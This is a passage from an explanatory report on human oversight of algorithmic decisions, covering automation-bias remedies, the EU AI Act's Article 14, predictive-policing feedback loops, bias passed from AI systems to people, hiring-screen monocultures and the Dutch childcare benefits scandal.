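Designers can also make people pause before accepting advice. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) mentions "cognitive forcing functions", interface steps that prompt people to think more carefully about a recommendation. In the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people who first took an implicit association test, a timed task meant to reveal unconscious stereotypes, were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job.

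Another option is to show how confident the system is. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, recommend that software for doctors show uncertainty. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. AI assistance did not improve their accuracy on average. It worked best when the AI was confident and the radiologist was unsure, and uncertain AI advice made performance worse. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, proposes showing AI advice only when the clinician is unsure.

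Showing uncertainty could also widen a gap between groups. A credit score is usually less certain for applicants with little credit history, and a loan officer who sees a wide margin of error may turn them down to be safe. None of these studies tested this.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that tested how much it matters which of two plausible scores an admissions officer sees. The researchers built two equally accurate models for a selective US university. Both scored applicants from 1 to 10, but their scores differed for more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the officer.

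Showing officers the higher of an applicant's two scores did not meaningfully raise the applicant's chance of admission, even when the scores were far apart. The officers never saw the second score or any margin of error, so the experiment did not test whether showing uncertainty helps. The results suggest that experienced staff can keep arbitrary differences between models from deciding who gets in. But officers who barely respond to a score may also gain little from it when it is right.

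Of these remedies, only bias charts, flags and the implicit association test have results on differences between groups, and the result for bias charts is unreliable. The studies of explanations, uncertainty and the order of advice measured accuracy or overall decisions, so their results may not apply to gaps between groups, which can grow even as accuracy improves.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

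Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able, as appropriate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
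- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- stop the system safely.

An extra rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as images of their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

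These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before that date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in technical standards and national supervision among the reasons for amending the Act. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act will now apply from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. These uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

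Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, but it does not say how many of its errors they must catch or require them to catch errors equally well for every group. Awareness alone may achieve little, since the warning in the European experiment did not stop the biased system from influencing people's choices.

Oversight requirements will also be hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for judging whether oversight is effective or whether overseers recognize their own automation bias.

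An agency could test its staff by giving them practice cases with known wrong recommendations and counting how many they correct in each group. With 100 such cases per group, it would usually detect a difference if staff caught 60% of the errors in one group and 40% in the other. The test should also include correct recommendations, because someone who overrode everything would catch every error.

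The 2026 amendment should also make it easier to check real decisions. It allows organizations that use the systems, as well as developers, to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. This helps because the gap in final decisions depends on overrides, which the developer may never see. The amendment also softened a separate duty on training. Organizations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI, but now they must take measures to support that understanding.

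### Whether oversight rules legitimize flawed systems

Ben Green, co-author of the pretrial experiments with Chen, argues that oversight rules can do harm. Green (2022) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, so the policies create "a false sense of security". An agency can adopt a faulty system on the grounds that a person will check it, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

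Some evidence supports this view. Lee, Alvero and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate. Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city also made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm.

People sometimes correct a system, even for the groups it treats worst, so the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad. Lee, Alvero and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and colleagues of child protection in Allegheny County, where the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and White children in the rate of investigation, but staff narrowed it to 9%. Teams in Colorado also kept investigations more equal than the algorithm alone would have.

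Green also criticizes agencies for assuming that oversight works without checking, and these successes don't answer that criticism. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The agency could adopt the system only after democratic review and approval of the plan. Under such a rule, Allegheny's results would count in favor of its tool, and Kentucky's would count against adding recommendations in the same way there.

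The proposal is difficult to put into practice because an agency can't have evidence about how its own staff use a tool before they have used it. A limited randomized trial, like the one in Dane County, could provide that evidence before full adoption. Small agencies might struggle to run one and would have to rely on results from similar places. Even so, requiring some evidence seems better than assuming that a person's presence alone is a safeguard.

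### When human review only looks fairer

People consider algorithms less fair than human judges, and adding a human reviewer can change that impression without correcting any errors. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants in two experiments to evaluate decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. A human made some of the decisions, an algorithm made others, and a human who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation made the rest.

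Overall, participants considered the third procedure as fair as a human decision, even when the human barely examined the recommendation. This held fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token review makes a flawed process seem legitimate.

This supports Green's concern about legitimacy, but it doesn't show how well reviewers correct errors, because participants only evaluated the procedures. If a judge approved every recommendation, the system's errors and its gap between groups would stay the same, but many people would still regard the process as fair.

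## How errors grow through feedback and shared systems

An error in one decision can lead to errors in others. It can enter the records used to train the next model, change how people judge later cases, recur when an applicant tries another employer, or trigger penalties that the person has no way to contest. Each of these happens only under certain conditions, and changing those conditions can limit the damage.

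### Decisions that produce the next training data

If a police department sends patrols where its records show the most crime, it will find more crime there, partly because its officers are looking there. The new records then influence where the next patrols go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents this process with an urn of colored balls.

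Imagine two districts, A and B, with equal crime. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Every day the department draws a ball at random, sends its only officer to that district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same color. Nobody records anything in the other district. One possible run looks like this:

| Crimes found | Records in A | Records in B | Chance that the next patrol goes to A |
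|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| First crime, in A | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Second crime, in A | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Third crime, in B | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Fourth crime, in A | 4 | 2 | 67% |

An early find in A makes further finds there more likely, but each new record changes A's share less as the records accumulate. With 4 records in A and 2 in B, one more crime in A raises its share from 67% to 71%. With 400 and 200, it adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share therefore settles at a level that depends on early luck. If each district starts with one record, every long-run share is equally likely, so half the time one district ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols. If the department starts with 60 records in A and 40 in B, perhaps because of past policing, A's share will usually stay within about 10 percentage points of 60%.

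All the patrols end up in one district only if crime rates differ, but even a small difference is enough. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. Patrols in proportion to crime would give B 52.4% of them. But if B gets a share *s* of patrols, its share of newly recorded crimes is

11*s* / (11*s* + 10(1 − *s*))

District B's share of new records is always higher than its share of existing records, unless that share is already 0 or 100%. For example, if B has 60% of existing records, it will get 62.3% of new ones. B's share of all records therefore keeps rising toward 100%, though sometimes very slowly. If each district starts with 100 records, B will have only about 56% of all records by the time A has 1,000.

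The drift is faster when old records drop out of the data. Ensign and colleagues removed old records over time in a simulation based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 57% of officers to the higher-crime of two neighborhoods, but the simulation eventually sent all of them there.

The runaway feedback depends on the department learning only from the places it patrols. Crimes reported by residents weaken it because they come from both neighborhoods. If the Oakland simulation gave equal weight to residents' reports and crimes found by patrols, the researchers' formula implies that about 60% of patrols would go to the busier neighborhood, which is close to the right share. This assumes that residents report the same share of crimes in both neighborhoods.

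Ensign and colleagues also propose discarding records in proportion to patrols. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patrols go to district A and 100 to district B, and each patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime. The patrols find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If the department discards 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, it keeps 9 from each, which correctly shows that crime is equal in the two districts. Sending patrols to districts at random would also show this. Neither method is reliable if officers record the same conduct more readily in one district. These results come from theory and simulation, so they don't establish how strong the effect is in a real police department.

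Lenders can have a similar problem, because they see repayment only from people they approve. If a bank wrongly considers a group risky, it could discover the mistake by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject, though some of them would default.

### People who learn the system's bias

Bias can also pass from a system to its users and affect the decisions they make without it. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed a small bias from people to a model and then to other people:

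1. **People judge.** Fifty participants each saw 100 sets of 12 faces for half a second per set, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.
2. **A model learns from them.** A neural network trained on these 5,000 answers chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.
3. **New people work with the model.** Another 50 participants gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could then change their own. Their first answers were "more sad" 50% of the time before they began working with the model, and 61% of the time in the last of six blocks with it.

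Participants gave these first answers before seeing the model's answer for that set, so they were not simply copying it.

The model exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same slight bias toward "more sad", it chose "more sad" every time. If nothing in the images predicts the answer, a model makes the fewest mistakes by always choosing the more common answer. A model trained on inconsistent human decisions, such as nurses' triage ratings, could exaggerate a small bias against one group for the same reason.

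Participants' bias did not grow when they saw other people's answers instead of the model's. When they saw the model's answers but believed they came from a person, bias grew less than when the answers were labeled as an AI's, reaching 55% in the last block. Both the model's stronger bias and its label as an AI seem to have contributed to the growth.

In another experiment, which is closer to bias between groups, participants looked at six faces and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men. Afterward, they chose White men 38% of the time, up from 32%. There was no such increase among participants who saw abstract patterns instead.

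These experiments do not show a complete feedback loop, because the researchers never trained a second model on the answers of people who had learned the bias. They also did not test how long the bias lasts. The same kind of learning can improve people's judgments. When people estimated what share of dots on a screen was moving to the right, working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points.

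In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested what happens when the AI is switched off. Participants classified tissue images as positive or negative for an invented disease, depending on whether dark or light cells were more common. The simulated AI was right about most images but always wrong about those with 40% dark and 60% light cells. The table shows how often people misclassified those images.

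| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, AI and then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2, no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3, AI and then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3, no AI and then AI | 7% | 37% |

In both experiments, people who had used the AI kept making many of its mistakes after it was removed. They also tended to apply its bias to new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. Practicing alone first did not protect them. Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough either, since 81% of participants in the third experiment said they had noticed some. The second phase immediately followed the first, so the results provide little evidence about whether the bias would last for days or months.

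In a rental experiment, a biased model made people's bids more unequal but had no lasting effect. Wang, Liang and Yin, in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, analyzed data from 459 people who acted as travel agents and bid on New York apartments. Some of them saw a model's estimate of the lowest price the host would accept. Black hosts in the data charged less than White hosts for similar places, and the more biased model used race to predict lower prices for them. People who saw that model's estimates typically bid less for Black hosts' apartments, by about 8% of the client's budget, or $16 on a $200 budget. With the less biased model, the difference was under 1%. Explanations of the estimates made the bids more unequal.

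When participants then bid without the model, those who had used it did not differ significantly from those who had not. Participants had only 10 tasks with the model and did not find out whether their bids had succeeded, so they may have had too little to learn from. The tissue experiments had 40 or 60 images with AI advice, and the face experiment had 300 sets. People may therefore need repeated exposure to a consistent bias before they adopt it, but no study varied the amount of exposure while keeping the task the same.

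A warning can reduce the effect. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, some participants read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. After the AI was switched off, they misclassified 13% to 14% of the images it had always got wrong, compared with 24% to 31% for participants who had not read the warning. The warning did not significantly reduce the spread of the bias to ambiguous images. In another experiment, people who had read it still made more errors than people who had never used the AI. A hospital or employer could check for learned bias by having staff judge some cases without the system and comparing their errors across groups over time.

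### Many employers, one vendor

Suppose someone applies to four employers, each of which rejects half of its applicants. If the four decisions are independent, the chance of being rejected by all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%. If all four use the same verdict from one system, the chance is 50%. In both cases, each employer rejects half of its applicants and the average applicant passes two of the four screens, so no single employer would notice anything unusual. Sharing a system also makes it more likely that a good candidate is wrongly rejected by all four. If each employer wrongly rejects 20% of good candidates, this happens to 0.16% of them when the decisions are independent and 20% when the employers share a verdict.

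*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined this with data from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants using online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

Applicants play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5, on average 58% of applicants for a position. Pymetrics keeps the game results for 330 days and reuses them if the person applies elsewhere. So even if employers have different models, those models score the same person on much the same information.

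Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. These pooled rates all pass the four-fifths rule, but the gaps were larger in particular jobs. Bommasani and colleagues counted adverse impact wherever a group's rate failed the rule and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

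| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra applications recommended if the group had matched the highest rate there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

This happened even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model and the games do not directly ask about race. The number of affected positions may be higher, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race and the researchers excluded positions with too few who did. Official guidance for New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools appears to allow a vendor to pool data across employers, which could hide this kind of gap.

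The models also rejected some people everywhere they applied. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. If the decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 42%, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues compared the results more carefully, using the rejection rates of the positions people actually applied to, and still found that significantly more people were rejected everywhere than chance would produce. But about 84% of applicants applied to just one position, and only 522 applied to exactly ten, so the 4% represents about 20 people.

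For comparison, the researchers reanalyzed an experiment that had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, which did not all rely on one screening vendor. The share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was close to what independent decisions would produce. With four applications, for example, it was 29%, compared with an expected 33%. This fits the idea that varied screening gives people more separate chances.

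However, the invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Even employers who never shared a vendor would often agree about a very strong or very weak candidate, so the comparison can't show how much of the repeated rejection came from sharing a vendor. Bommasani and colleagues also couldn't tell which rejections were mistakes, because they had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs. Their data contain recommendations rather than hiring outcomes, although they expect that employers rejected most people who were not recommended.

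Variation between models protects applicants somewhat from being rejected everywhere, even when the models come from one vendor. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But few people can apply that widely. In a simulation where people applied to positions connected to their earlier choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

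Using different vendors would help only if their systems made different mistakes, which is less likely if the systems were trained on similar data or share an underlying model. An employer could also have staff review a random sample of the applicants its system rejects. This would give some of them a second chance and show how often the system rejects good candidates.

### A wrong flag that is hard to contest

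A mistaken flag does more damage if an agency acts on it before checking the facts and the person flagged can't find out what it was based on. This happened in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority used a self-learning model to score benefit claims for the risk that they were inaccurate, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that one input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship.

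The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. Most were from low-income families, and ethnic minorities were disproportionately affected, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The scandal brought down the government. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) describes the model as a small but important part of the affair.

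Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes how Chermaine Leysner, a mother, received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay her childcare allowance going back to 2008. Such a demand can be unaffordable. A family that had received €800 a month for four years, for example, would owe €38,400.

It is unclear why the authority singled Leysner out. A copy of the article in the AI Incident Database suggests that one reason could be that she had twins and so needed more support. She was born in the Netherlands and has Surinamese roots. Since the reason is unknown, her case shows what an accusation could do to a family, but not necessarily what the model did.

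The tax authority also kept secret blacklists that included unsubstantiated signs of possible fraud for two decades. People on them could not find out why they were listed or defend themselves. An audit found that officials had focused on people with "a non-Western appearance". Being listed also raised a family's risk score for childcare benefits. An official's unfounded suspicion could therefore lead to a high score, and anyone who saw both might have taken the score as independent confirmation.

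Checking a flag before imposing a penalty can prevent much of this harm. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 families make fraudulent claims, and a system flags 80% of them and 5% of the honest families. It will flag 800 fraudulent families and 4,950 honest ones, so 86% of the flagged families will be honest. If the agency demands repayment from every flagged family, 4,950 honest families will have to contest the demand. If a caseworker first examines the documents and clears nine in ten of the honest families, 495 will still face a wrongful demand. The caseworker has to look at new evidence, such as receipts from the childcare provider, because rereading the score or the blacklist would only repeat the original mistake.

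Child protection in Allegheny County is a partial counterexample because the staff who screened calls there disregarded some of the wrong scores. When they did follow one, the result was an investigation, which burdens an innocent family but gives the agency a chance to discover the mistake before taking more serious action.

In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026). An agency that continues to use such profiling could investigate a random sample of claims as well as the flagged ones. If flagged claims from one group were fraudulent no more often than that group's claims in general, the agency would know that its system was subjecting those families to extra scrutiny for no benefit.
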